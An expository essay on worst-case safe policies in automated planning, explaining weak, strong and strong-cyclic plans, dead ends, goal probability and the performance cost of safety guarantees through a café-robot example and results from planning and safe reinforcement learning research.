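# Worst-case safe policies: when none exists, and what they cost in performance

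## What it means for a policy to be safe in the worst case

A policy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each situation. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a trading program or a person working from a checklist. A policy is safe in the worst case if no outcome that the agent's model of the world allows, however unlikely, leads to failure. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that derives policies from a description of actions and goals, have looked for such guarantees since at least the 1990s. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998) gave a procedure for finding plans that reach their goal whichever outcomes occur.

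Often no policy is safe in the worst case, and one that is may leave useful actions unused or earn less reward than a policy with a small chance of failure. This loss of performance matters most where several developers compete, because a developer who gives up the worst-case guarantee can offer an agent that does more.

### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans

Suppose a café robot has to bring a glass from the counter to a table. It can pick the glass up with its gripper, which either holds it or lets it slip back upright onto the counter. It can also slide a tray under the glass, which is slow but always works. It can then take the stairs, where it may stumble and break the glass, or the ramp, which takes longer but always gets it to the table. The café has only one such glass.

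Planning researchers call this a fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) problem, in which an action can have several outcomes and the robot sees which one has occurred before it acts again. The description contains no probabilities because, according to Nau (2025) in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, they may not be available, and a designer may want a policy that works for all possible outcomes anyway.

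*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution. A weak plan has some chance of success. "Grip the glass, then take the stairs" is a weak plan because it works if the grip holds and the robot keeps its footing. A weak plan need not contain an action for every state it can lead to (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023, *PRP Rebooted*), and usually doesn't. This one has no instruction for what to do if the glass slips.

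A strong plan reaches the goal whatever happens. "Use the tray, then the ramp" is a strong plan that finishes in two steps. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, add that a strong plan reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps. The number is bounded because a strong plan never visits the same state twice, so it has to finish if the model has finitely many states.

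"Grip until the glass holds, then take the ramp" is a strong-cyclic plan. It may loop, but the goal remains reachable from every state it can lead to. Its guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that if the robot keeps trying, every possible outcome eventually occurs. Without that assumption, the glass could slip every time. Even with it, the number of attempts has no limit, and *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) concludes that if every action has a positive cost, a policy with a loop can accumulate an arbitrarily large total cost before it succeeds.

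Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, describe weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans as games that differ in who picks the outcomes of actions. A friendly player picks them for a weak plan, and a hostile player for a strong one. For a strong-cyclic plan, the hostile player picks first, for as many steps as it likes but not forever, and then the friendly player takes over. Against "grip until it holds, then take the ramp", the hostile player can make the glass slip forty times, but the friendly player will still get it to the table afterwards. If the plan uses the stairs instead, the hostile player can break the glass before the friendly player takes over. Pistore and Vardi prove that when the goal is only to reach a certain state, strong-cyclic is the only grade between weak and strong, even if the players alternate in more complicated ways.

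The broken glass is a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes dead ends from states that are hopeless only under a particular policy. A robot that waits at the counter forever will never deliver the glass, but the counter is not a dead end, because a better policy would succeed from there. Dead ends can also be less visible than breakage. In a model of a café robot in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023), picking up an item may succeed or may leave the robot without charge. If the robot can't get to a charger, the task ends there.

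Now suppose the staff close the ramp for repairs. The robot and the stairs are no worse than before, but the stairs are now the only route and taking them may break the glass, so neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists any longer. In the terms of *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026), the counter was "strong-winning" and is now only "weak-winning".

### Adding probabilities

Suppose the gripper holds 8 times in 10 and the robot gets down the stairs safely 99 times in 100. If the actions also have rewards or costs, the problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities.

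The goal probability of a policy is the chance that it ever reaches the goal from a given state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which every policy has a goal probability of zero. They separate problems with avoidable dead ends, where some policy reaches the goal from the starting state with probability 1, from problems where no policy does. Closing the ramp moves the café from the first group to the second.

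Return is the total reward an agent collects, usually averaged over runs. The robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each attempt with the gripper, 3 for the tray, 1 for the stairs and 5 for the ramp. A gripper that holds 8 times in 10 needs 1.25 attempts on average. The policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Kind of plan | Goal probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
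| Tray, then ramp | Strong | 1 | 2 |
| Grip until it holds, then ramp | Strong-cyclic | 1 | 3.75 |
| Grip until it holds, then stairs | Weak | 0.99 | 7.65 |
| Leave the glass on the counter | None | 0 | 0 |

The policy that uses the stairs earns about twice as much as the next best and breaks one glass in a hundred. Its average of 7.65 doesn't include a penalty for broken glasses, but a penalty would change the ranking only if it were high. A penalty of $D$ points per broken glass lowers the average by $D/100$, so the stairs stay ahead of the ramp until $D$ reaches 390, or 39 times the reward for a delivery.

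The worst-case standard of safety requires that no outcome in the model leads to failure. The probabilistic standard requires that the probability of failure is at most some stated number, the risk threshold. Applying the worst-case standard requires only a list of the possible outcomes, while the probabilistic standard also requires knowing how likely they are. Suppose the café fits a handrail and the robot now stumbles once in a million trips. Under a risk threshold of one in a thousand, the stairs were unacceptable before and are acceptable now. They still fail the worst-case standard, because a stumble is still possible.

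*Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point formally by reading one MDP in two ways. In the ordinary reading, the next state is random and follows the stated probabilities. In the other, an opponent picks any next state whose probability is above zero, so the sizes of the nonzero probabilities don't matter.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give two reasons to ignore the sizes of the probabilities, at least when one asks only whether something happens with probability 0 or 1. First, errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer. If the true rate of stumbles is 5 in 100 rather than the estimated 1 in 100, a verdict under the probabilistic standard may be wrong, but the worst-case verdict still holds. Second, anyone who settles for less than certainty has to explain why a given failure rate is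 acceptable, which they say is generally not easy.

This robustness has a limit, though, because the worst-case standard depends heavily on which outcomes the model includes, even if it doesn't depend on their exact probabilities. If the model includes "the tray tips over and the glass breaks", even at one in a billion, there is no longer a strong plan. The stairs look perfectly safe if the model leaves out the stumble. Somebody has to decide which remote possibilities count as possible, and that decision largely determines which risks are ignored, as a risk threshold otherwise would.

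*Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) states that, given fairness, a strong-cyclic policy reaches the goal "almost surely", which means with probability 1. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong solutions as winning against an adversary and strong-cyclic solutions as winning against nature. In the café, ten slips in a row happen about once in ten million deliveries, and an endless run of slips has probability zero. The strong-cyclic plan therefore gives up very little certainty of arriving, but it guarantees no limit on how long the delivery takes.

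### Reaching a goal and avoiding a bad state

So far the goal has been to reach a certain state, but many safety requirements are about never entering a bad one. Pistore and Vardi call these reachability and maintainability goals. Plainer names are "reach goal" and "avoidance goal". *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) defines an avoidance task by a set of fail states. A solution is a policy that never enters a fail state on any finite or infinite run.

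A policy can avoid a bad outcome without reaching its goal. With the ramp closed, a robot that leaves the glass on the counter satisfies "never break a glass" but fails "bring the glass to the table". Standing still is sometimes enough to avoid a bad outcome, but not always. In one of Pistore and Vardi's examples, an agent stacks blocks into towers, and no policy guarantees a standing tower, because even while the agent waits, something may bump the table and knock the towers down.

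Certainty also works differently for avoidance goals and reach goals. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) recalls a known result that, for avoidance goals in MDPs with finitely many states, winning "surely", winning with probability 1 and winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1 are equivalent. The first two are equivalent because a policy that can enter a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the run up to that point also has a probability above zero. Avoiding the bad state with probability 1 therefore means avoiding it under every possible outcome. A reach goal can fail through an infinite run of slips that has probability 0, so a strong-cyclic plan can succeed with probability 1 without being strong.

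Avoidance goals have no equivalent of "keep trying" that gives up the worst-case guarantee but keeps the probability of harm at zero. If no policy is certain to avoid the bad state, then the probability of harm has a lower bound above zero that holds for every policy. This bound may be tiny, but only the probabilistic standard has a risk threshold for judging whether it is small enough.

### What the guarantee costs against a rival

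A worst-case standard can reduce an agent's performance in three ways, all of which can happen in the café. First, there may be no policy that meets the standard. When the ramp is closed, none does, so the robot does nothing. Second, enforcing the standard can block useful actions. With the ramp open, the café might install a filter, which researchers call a shield, that checks each action before the robot takes it. If the shield forbids the stairs whenever the robot is holding something, it prevents broken glasses but also stops the robot from carrying napkins downstairs, which a fall couldn't damage. Third, the return can be lower even when a qualifying policy exists and nothing goes wrong. The strong plan earns 2 points, while the stairs earn 7.65.

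These losses make the robot less competitive because the task remains possible. Another café across the street sends its robot down the stairs and delivers 99 of every 100 glasses. Customers who judge the cafés by deliveries will prefer that one. If nobody could deliver the glass, a café whose robot didn't try would lose no business.

Two examples from Kolobov and colleagues suggest that whether the rival is reckless depends on how bad failure would be. In one, a fan with an expensive concert ticket remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet will almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is far cheaper, but a missed connection means a missed concert. They argue that a rational agent takes the airline, since the loss is only the price of the ticket. In the other example, climbers are planning an ascent of Everest. They may put an infinite price on their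 lives, yet every route to the summit has some chance of killing them, so every policy has an infinite expected cost and the climbers can't use expected cost to choose between them. Kolobov and colleagues propose maximising the probability of success first, then choosing the cheapest policy among those that do so. Neither example has a policy that guarantees success. A climber who insisted on a guarantee would have to stay at home, which might be the right choice but would mean giving up the climb.

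A gap in performance between two policies therefore means little unless the risk taken by the better-performing policy is also reported. A café owner can choose between a robot that scores 7.65 but breaks one glass in a hundred and a cautious robot that scores 2 and breaks none. If the owner sees only the scores, the cautious robot looks like a failure.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei turn this into an explicit rule for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they keep the task reward separate from a cost for unsafe events. The agent should maximise its return $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the average cost of policy $\pi$ and $d$ is a limit that a person chooses. They rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Of two agents that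 keep it, one ranks higher if it does better on either return or the rate of unsafe events during training, and no worse on the other.

Their own results from 2019 show why the rule is needed. They trained several algorithms on 18 simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that an algorithm trained with no regard for safety had a return of 1 and a violation of 1, where violation means cost above the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization reached a return of 0.784, more than three times the 0.24 reached by PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for unsafe events as it learns. But much of that lead came from exceeding the cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization had a violation of 0.593, against 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian.

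Even a pair of numbers like this can leave out some of the risk. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare the return and cost of the final policy. An agent that learns in the real world can do damage during training, so Ray and colleagues also measure the average cost over all of training.

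## Why a guaranteed plan often does not exist

When the café closed its ramp, the robot lost its only strong plan. A planner can prove that no strong plan remains, without trying every policy, by working backwards from the goal with the 1998 procedure of Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso. Jensen and Veloso built this procedure into their own planner in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2000) and collected several problems that the procedure cannot solve.

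### Working backwards from the goal

The algorithm starts with the set of goal states. It adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes are all in the set, and repeats this until the set includes the start state or stops growing. If the set includes the start state, a strong plan exists, and it consists of the actions that allowed each state to be added. If the set stops growing first, no strong plan exists.

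In symbols, let $V$ be the current set and let $\delta(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. Each round adds the strong preimage of $V$:

$$\{\, s : \delta(s,a) \subseteq V \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

With the ramp open, the algorithm takes two rounds in the café example. $V$ starts as "glass on the table". The first round adds "robot has the glass", because the ramp leads only to the table. (The stairs could not have added this state, since one of their outcomes is a broken glass, which is outside $V$.) The second round adds the start state, "glass on the counter", because the tray always works, so "tray, then ramp" is a strong plan. The number of rounds equals the number of steps the plan needs in the worst case, and Jensen and Veloso note that the algorithm returns a strong plan that minimizes this number.

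With the ramp closed, the first round adds nothing, because the stairs are the only way to get the glass to the table and taking them can break it. The set therefore never grows beyond the goal. The algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a strong plan whenever one exists, so this result proves that the model has none.

Strong-cyclic planning uses a looser test. Suppose the ramp is open again but the tray is missing. The first round still adds "robot has the glass". The second adds nothing, because the gripper may slip and leave the glass on the counter, which isn't in the set yet. The algorithm then provisionally adds the weak preimage, which contains every state with an action that has at least one outcome in the set. Next, it removes any provisional state whose action can lead outside both the set and the provisional states. The counter state stays, because using the gripper there leads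 either to a held glass or back to the counter. If no provisional state remains, the algorithm adds another layer of them and prunes again, in case a larger group leads only to itself and to the set. It fails when there are no more layers to add.

Geffner and Geffner (2018) write both kinds of plan as logical constraints that differ in one formula in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*. For a strong-cyclic plan, a state counts as at most $j+1$ steps from the goal if *some* possible next state is at most $j$ steps away, whereas for a strong plan *all* possible next states must be that close.

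Neither algorithm can find a guaranteed plan if the agent can't avoid the risk of entering a dead end. Both algorithms add a state to the set, even provisionally, only if some sequence of outcomes leads from it to the goal. No sequence leads from a broken glass to a delivery, so they never add "glass broken", however many layers they build. Any action that might break the glass therefore has a possible outcome that stays outside the set.

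The exclusion spreads backwards. PR2, the planner of Muise and colleagues, keeps a list of forbidden state-action pairs, where taking the action in that state could lead to a dead end. If every action in a state is forbidden, PR2 treats that state as a dead end too and forbids the actions that could lead to it. In the café with the closed ramp, PR2 forbids the stairs because the glass could break there. A robot holding the glass then has no permitted action that leads to a delivery, so PR2 also forbids the gripper and the tray. It therefore treats "robot has the glass" as a dead end, like "glass broken", even though the robot delivers the glass from that state 99 times in 100.

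Geffner and Geffner recall that the policies that reach the goal with probability 1 are exactly the strong-cyclic ones. So if no strong-cyclic plan exists, we learn only that the best possible goal probability is below 1, whether it is 0.999999 or 0.

### Twenty steps and two thousand

Suppose a robot has to carry out 20 steps in order, with no alternative to any of them. Each step works with probability 0.9995 and otherwise destroys the robot.

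The backward computation stops after the first round, which adds no states because the last step can lead to either the goal or a wrecked robot, and the wrecked state is never in the set. The strong-cyclic algorithm also finds no plan, because pruning removes every provisional state. Yet a robot that carries out the steps reaches the goal with probability $0.9995^{20}$, or about 0.99.

Now suppose the modeller decides that a failure this rare isn't worth listing and deletes it. Each round of the computation adds one more step, and after 20 rounds the set includes the start. There is now a strong plan, although nothing about the robot has changed. The same thing happens at any length:

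| Necessary steps | Actual goal probability | Guaranteed plan if the model lists the failure | Guaranteed plan if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 0.990 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 0.905 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.368 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | No | Yes |

Neither of the last two columns distinguishes a policy that rarely fails from one that usually fails. At 20 steps, the robot fails slightly less than once in 100 runs, so the missing guarantee shouldn't concern anyone who would accept a risk of one in a hundred. At 2,000 steps, it fails 63 times in 100, and anyone who deleted the rare outcome would wrongly consider the plan guaranteed.

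The goal probability for $n$ steps, each with failure probability $p$, is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is small, this is close to $e^{-np}$, so it depends mainly on the product $np$, which is 0.01 for the 20 steps and 1 for the 2,000. A goal probability of 0.99 over 2,000 steps requires each step to fail at most about once in 200,000 attempts.

A compromise that keeps the worst-case standard but ignores any outcome less likely than, say, one in a thousand is risky for long plans, as the table shows. Such a cutoff limits the risk of each step, rather than the risk of the whole policy as a risk threshold does. The difference hardly matters for short plans, but most runs of a long plan can include at least one ignored outcome, even if each is negligible at its own step.

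The example also depends on the failures being irrecoverable. If a failed step instead sent the robot back to the beginning, a strong-cyclic plan would exist whatever the number of steps, and the robot would be sure to arrive eventually. For a 2,000-step route, it would need about 3,440 steps on average. Jensen and Veloso test their planner on a problem of this type, in which an agent walking along a beam may fall off at each step and then has to return to the start. There is no strong plan, since the agent could keep falling, but there is a strong-cyclic one even for a beam with thousands of positions.

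### A baby, a power plant and a football match

Jensen and Veloso describe three problems in which the agent doesn't control part of the environment. In the first, which they take from Schoppers (1987), a robot holds a block at height 0 and has to lift it to height 3, one level at a time. A baby hits the robot at every step. Each hit may break the robot, and nothing in the model can repair it.

The backward computation gets a little further here than in the 20-step example. The goal is any state with the block at height 3, whether or not the robot still works. In this model a lift succeeds if the robot was working when the lift began, so the first round adds "height 2, robot working". The second round adds nothing, because a lift from height 1 may end at height 2 with the robot broken. The start state is therefore never added, and strong-cyclic planning can't add it either, since a broken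 robot is a dead end.

The baby thus has two chances to ruin the task, one during each of the first two lifts. Jensen and Veloso give no probabilities, but if one hit in a hundred broke the robot, lifting without delay would succeed about 98% of the time. They consider this the only reasonable strategy, and it is hard to think of a better one, since lowering the block would only give the baby more time.

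The second problem is a power plant with a reactor, four heat exchangers and four turbines. Its model has $2^{24}$ states, nearly 17 million. Any number of exchangers and turbines can fail at any time, and failures are permanent. A failed heat exchanger leaks water from the inner loop to the outer one, so the plant has to block that exchanger. The reactor always produces at least one unit of energy. If all the exchangers or all the turbines fail, that energy can't leave the plant, and the reactor overheats.

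Jensen and Veloso sort the states into three groups. In a good state, the plant has shut off its failed units, can carry energy away and produces as much as customers demand. A bad state misses some of these requirements but is recoverable. In a failed state, the reactor will overheat whatever anyone does. The task is to get from any bad state to a good one. If nothing else breaks, this takes a single round of simultaneous control actions. For example, if two exchangers have failed and production is 1 unit but demand is 2, the plant blocks both exchangers and raises production to 2.

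But while the plant blocks two exchangers, a third may fail, leaving the plant in a bad state, or all the turbines may fail, leaving it in a failed state. Since this can happen from every bad state, neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists.

That result depends on how many simultaneous failures the modeller allows. If the model permitted only one further failure in total, and at least two exchangers and two turbines were still working, the plant could carry out its repairs, deal with the new failure if it came, and be sure of reaching a good state within two rounds. It has no such guarantee if the number of further failures is unlimited. Which assumption fits a real plant depends on how its machinery fails, which the planning algorithm can't determine.

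In the third problem, two teams play football on a grid. The team with the ball tries to get a player with the ball in front of the opponents' goal while no opponent is in the goal area. An opponent who starts there may be enough to prevent this, so no strong plan covers every starting position. Strong plans do exist for some other positions, and the backward computation can list these positions because it collects every state from which the team is certain to score whatever the other side does. Jensen and Veloso point out that this list is useful even though it doesn't cover the whole game.

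The worst-case assumption is more realistic for football than for the other two problems. Opponents choose the moves that hurt most, so a team that assumes they will isn't being especially pessimistic. Turbines don't choose when to fail, so it is much more pessimistic to assume that they will all fail at the most damaging moment. That assumption is why the power plant has no guaranteed plan.

These three problems show how a guaranteed plan can fail to exist, but not how often that happens. Jensen and Veloso use the first two to motivate a planner that accepts plans without guarantees, so they picked problems that need one.

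### When doing nothing is enough

An agent with no guaranteed plan can still refuse to act. Whether that counts as safe depends on the kind of goal.

When the goal is to reach some state, doing nothing never helps. If an idle robot stays where it is, idling leads only to its current state. Idling therefore can't add that state to the set of states with a guaranteed plan, because the state would already have to be in the set through some other action.

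For a goal of avoiding some state, the computation instead starts with every state except the bad ones and removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The agent can stay safe forever from any state that remains. If idling never changes the state, nothing is removed, because the agent can always stay inside the set by idling. The café robot can therefore guarantee that it will never break a glass, by leaving all of them on the counter.

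The promise fails when the environment keeps changing while the agent waits. In the power plant, any action, including idling, can result in every turbine failing, so the first round removes all the states and none is safe. The plant can't switch its reactor off either, because in the model the reactor always produces some energy. If the modeller added a shutdown that always worked immediately, a policy could guarantee that the plant never overheated, but the plant would also stop supplying electricity. Similarly, the model doesn't let the robot with the baby stand still, and even if it did, the next hit might break the robot.

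A designer can also get a guarantee by weakening the goal. Suppose the café asks its robot to "deliver the glass or leave it undamaged on the counter". The start state already satisfies this goal, so a plan with no actions counts as a strong plan, and the robot can meet the guarantee without delivering anything. A customer therefore learns little from a claim that an agent is safe in the worst case until they know whether an agent that did nothing would pass the same test.

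### How common the problem is

Kolobov and colleagues say that catastrophic failure must be considered in many real planning problems, such as those involving a Mars rover or a robot in a building with staircases. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) go further in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, saying that unavoidable dead ends are common in many probabilistic planning problems, particularly when actions can fail or resources are limited. They assembled 1,089 problems to test algorithms that compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal.

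The way these problems are built gives a rough lower bound on how many have no guaranteed plan. In three of the groups, 210 problems in total, the agent travels on a map where each road exists with probability 0.8, and it learns whether a road exists only when it first tries to use it. If the agent has to travel at all, no plan is guaranteed to work, because every road out of its starting place might be missing. With three roads, the chance of this is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

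Another 105 problems simulate an attack on a computer network. The attacker may try each exploit only once, and each try can fail, so all of them may fail and no plan guarantees a successful attack. Steinmetz and colleagues report that the probability of success is typically small in these problems.

Together these groups make up 315 of the 1,089 problems, or about 29%. The true share is probably much higher, because 900 of the problems have a limited budget, and a budget can remove a guarantee that depends on retrying. Suppose the café robot has no tray and its battery allows only five attempts with the gripper. "Grip until the glass holds", which used to succeed with probability 1, now fails when the gripper slips five times in a row, about once in 3,000 deliveries.

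Budgets also remove strong-cyclic plans as a separate middle grade of plan. If every outcome uses up some of the budget, the agent always has less left than before, so it can never return to exactly the same state. A strong-cyclic plan without loops is just a strong plan, so the agent either has a bound on its steps or has no guarantee.

Steinmetz and colleagues set the budgets at between 1 and 2 times the minimum needed to have any chance of reaching the goal. The minimum budget covers only a lucky run that uses as little as possible, so any setback that uses more makes the goal unreachable. Their results for Triangle Tireworld show this effect. In this problem, a car crosses a road network where it may get a flat tyre and only some places have spares. The car can reach its destination with certainty in the original version, but not in the version with a budget.

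By contrast, almost all the problems in the benchmarks for strong-cyclic planning that Muise and colleagues used to test PR2 have a strong-cyclic plan. Of the original 810 problems, only 10, about 1%, had none. The researchers removed these because some of the competing planners failed on them in unpredictable ways, and tested PR2 on the remaining 800, which came from 18 domains.

Researchers wrote these problems to compare planners that look for guaranteed plans, and a problem without one is not much use for that, so we can't conclude that guarantees are available 99% of the time in general. Several of the domains that Geffner and Geffner added, which Muise and colleagues also use, contain a dangerous short cut and a safe detour. In one, an agent has to get from one island to another, and can either swim, which risks drowning, or clear some animals off a bridge and walk across. In another,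 a miner can dig at a nearby site that is unsafe or at one further away. These domains test whether a planner can find the safe detour when a short cut is available. Without the bridge, the island agent would have no guaranteed plan, like the café robot with its ramp closed.

Strong plans are rarer even within this favourable selection. Geffner and Geffner ran planners on 15 domains to find strong-cyclic plans, then looked for strong plans. At least one planner found a strong plan in 8 of the 15. Some of the other 7 may have strong plans that the planners missed, since each planner had only an hour and a few gigabytes of memory per problem. But the beam walk, one of the 7, cannot have a strong plan because the agent can fall any number of times.

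When a planner leaves a problem unsolved, the problem may have no plan, or the planner may have failed to find one. In Geffner and Geffner's results, three of the four planners solved 80% of the 15 problems in the Tireworld domain, leaving 3 unsolved. Muise and colleagues later removed exactly 3 Tireworld problems because they had no strong-cyclic plan. These are probably the same 3, in which case the planners had already solved every solvable problem. Planners can also wrongly report that no plan exists. PRP, the predecessor of PR2, had a bug that made it declare three easy, solvable problems unsolvable. The backward algorithm may be complete in theory, but a bug in the software can still make it report that no guaranteed plan exists when one does.

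I would not read either 29% or 1% as an estimate of how often real tasks lack a guaranteed plan. One collection consists largely of problems where certainty is hard to achieve, and the other consists of problems whose authors required a guaranteed plan.

Neither figure describes the tasks that people give to robots or software agents. However, the conditions that remove a guarantee also apply to those tasks: a failure that nobody can undo, no route that avoids it, or a limit on the number of retries.

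Both collections also assume that the agent can see which state it is in. Jensen and Veloso note that a plan covering every state needs this, since the agent has to know which instruction applies. Suppose the café closes the stairs and opens a goods lift. Each morning either the lift or the ramp has a fault that will tip the glass, and a sign names the faulty one. The robot has a strong plan every day if it can read the sign. Otherwise it has none, because it has to make one choice that works in both cases. If the two faults are equally likely, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

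Poor sensors also interfere with retrying. A robot that can't sense whether the glass is in its gripper can't follow the instruction "grip until it holds". It may also deliver the glass without detecting that it has, so the designer must decide whether the guarantee requires the robot to detect success as well as achieve it. Limited observation can eliminate guaranteed plans but never add any, because a robot with perfect sensors can follow any policy that works with poor ones by ignoring the extra information.

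## Planning without a guarantee and how it fared in competitions

When the café's ramp is closed, no plan guarantees delivery, but a robot that takes the stairs still delivers 99 glasses in 100. To get those deliveries, a designer has to accept a plan without a guarantee. Researchers have tried planning for outcomes to go well, maximising the probability of success (or assigning a penalty to failure), ruling out only those strategies that another strategy beats, and replanning whenever something goes wrong. Replanning won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, although it seems the least careful of these approaches.

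### Optimistic planning

Jensen and Veloso wanted a planner that would return something useful for problems like the baby and the power plant, where the strong and strong-cyclic algorithms return nothing. Their optimistic algorithm also works backwards from the goal, but it adds the whole weak preimage in each round and never prunes it. The strong algorithm's condition $\delta(s,a) \subseteq V$ becomes

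$$\delta(s,a) \cap V \neq \varnothing$$

With the ramp closed, the first round adds "robot has the glass", because the stairs can lead to the table. The second adds "glass on the counter", which completes the algorithm's plan to pick the glass up and take the stairs. For the baby problem, the algorithm returns "keep lifting while the robot works". In every bad state of the power plant, it picks the action that would restore a good state in one step if nothing else failed.

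Each action in the plan is guaranteed only to have at least one outcome that brings the agent closer to the goal. If the algorithm finds no plan, the agent could not have reached the goal even with the best luck.

The weakness of optimistic planning shows when the café reopens the ramp. The first round now adds "robot has the glass" with two actions, the ramp and the stairs, since both can lead to the table. The optimistic plan lists both without favoring the safe one. Jensen and Veloso accept this, and recommend the older algorithms wherever a guaranteed plan exists and reaching the goal matters most.

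They also see a use for optimism when a guaranteed plan exists. In their example, a chain of $n$ ordinary steps runs beside a short cut that can finish in one. In one version, the short cut may loop forever. In the other, it may lead to a dead end, and the ordinary steps are uncertain too, so there is a strong-cyclic plan but no strong one. The strong-cyclic algorithm returns the long route in both versions, while the optimistic one returns the short cut. If $n$ is 1,000, most people would want the short cut if it failed once in a million attempts, but few would if it failed nine times in ten. Each algorithm returns the same plan whatever the failure rate, because its model contains no probabilities.

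### Maximising the chance of success and pricing failure

A planner that knows the probabilities can look for the policy with the highest goal probability. Kolobov and colleagues proposed this for the climbers on Everest, with cost as a tie-breaker. The best achievable goal probability $P^*$ satisfies

$$P(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P(s')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $P$ is 1 at the goal. The usual way to solve such an equation is to start with a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

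That can give the wrong answer here because the equation has more than one solution. Suppose the robot may wait at the counter, and the planner starts by giving the counter a value of 1, meaning that the robot is certain to deliver the glass from there. Waiting leads back to the counter, so the right-hand side is also 1 and the value never changes, although the true value with the ramp closed is 0.99. Kolobov and colleagues add a step to correct this. Once the values settle, the algorithm builds a graph of all the actions that look best, finds where they form loops, corrects the values there and continues.

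The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the goal as any other. If a strong-cyclic plan exists, it reaches the goal with probability 1, so the planner will find a policy that does too. Unlike optimistic planning, this method preserves a guarantee of reaching the goal whenever one exists.

It can be extravagant, though, because cost only breaks ties. Given one policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 at a cost of 2 and another that succeeds with probability 0.990001 at a cost of 2,000, it picks the second. Kolobov and colleagues' alternative is to charge a penalty $D$ for ending up in a dead end and minimise the average total cost. In the café with its ramp open, gripping the glass and taking the ramp costs 6.25 on average, and taking the stairs instead costs $2.25 + D/100$. The robot should switch to the ramp once $D$ exceeds 400. (This matches the earlier threshold of 390, because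 $D$ now also covers the 10 points that the café loses when the glass doesn't arrive.)

The simplest version of the penalty can give a state with some chance of reaching the goal a higher average cost than a dead end. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaching the goal once in 100 attempts and a dead end otherwise. The average cost from that state is $1.01 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100.01$, slightly more than the 100 for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues show that this can happen however large $D$ is. They fix it by letting the agent give up, at a cost of $D$, whenever continuing would cost at least that much. They also prove that once $D$ is high enough, the policy with the lowest average cost also maximises the probability of reaching the goal, so a designer can move between the two standards by changing $D$.

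But giving up now incurs the same penalty as hitting a dead end, so a robot that leaves the glass on the counter is penalised as much as one that breaks it. Raising $D$ therefore makes the robot accept more risk when it has no safe route, because an attempt that costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$ is better than giving up whenever $c < pD$. Maximising goal probability has the same effect. A climber who stays at home has a goal probability of zero, as does one who is certain to die on the way, so this criterion ranks an ascent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success above staying at home.

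A designer who thinks damage is worse than inaction needs to score the two separately. In the café's original scoring, leaving the glass on the counter earns 0 points and taking the stairs earns 7.65 before any penalty for breakage. With the ramp closed, the robot should leave the glass on the counter if the penalty for a breakage is more than 765 points.

### Best-effort strategies

A designer can rule out strategies that are plainly worse than others even when nobody knows the probabilities. Faella (2008) developed this idea for games that a player cannot be sure of winning. An environment here is a complete description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. One strategy beats another if it does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy beats.

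With the ramp closed, "tray, then stairs" beats "leave the glass on the counter", because it succeeds in every environment where the robot keeps its footing, and leaving the glass never succeeds. With the ramp open, "tray, then ramp" beats "tray, then stairs", because the ramp works whether or not the robot would stumble on the stairs. Best effort therefore rules out taking the stairs when the ramp is open, which optimistic planning allowed.

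A best-effort strategy always exists, and for a reach goal a planner can build one from two backward computations. The first finds the states with a strong plan, meaning one that reaches the goal however the environment responds. The second finds the states from which the agent can reach the goal if the environment responds favorably. The agent follows a strong plan wherever one exists. In the other states found by the second computation, it follows a route that could reach the goal, and switches to a strong plan if it enters a state that has one. In the remaining states the goal is unreachable, so any action will do.

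If the start state has a strong plan, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A winning strategy succeeds in every environment, so it beats any strategy that fails in at least one. A designer can therefore ask for a best-effort strategy without first checking whether a winning one exists.

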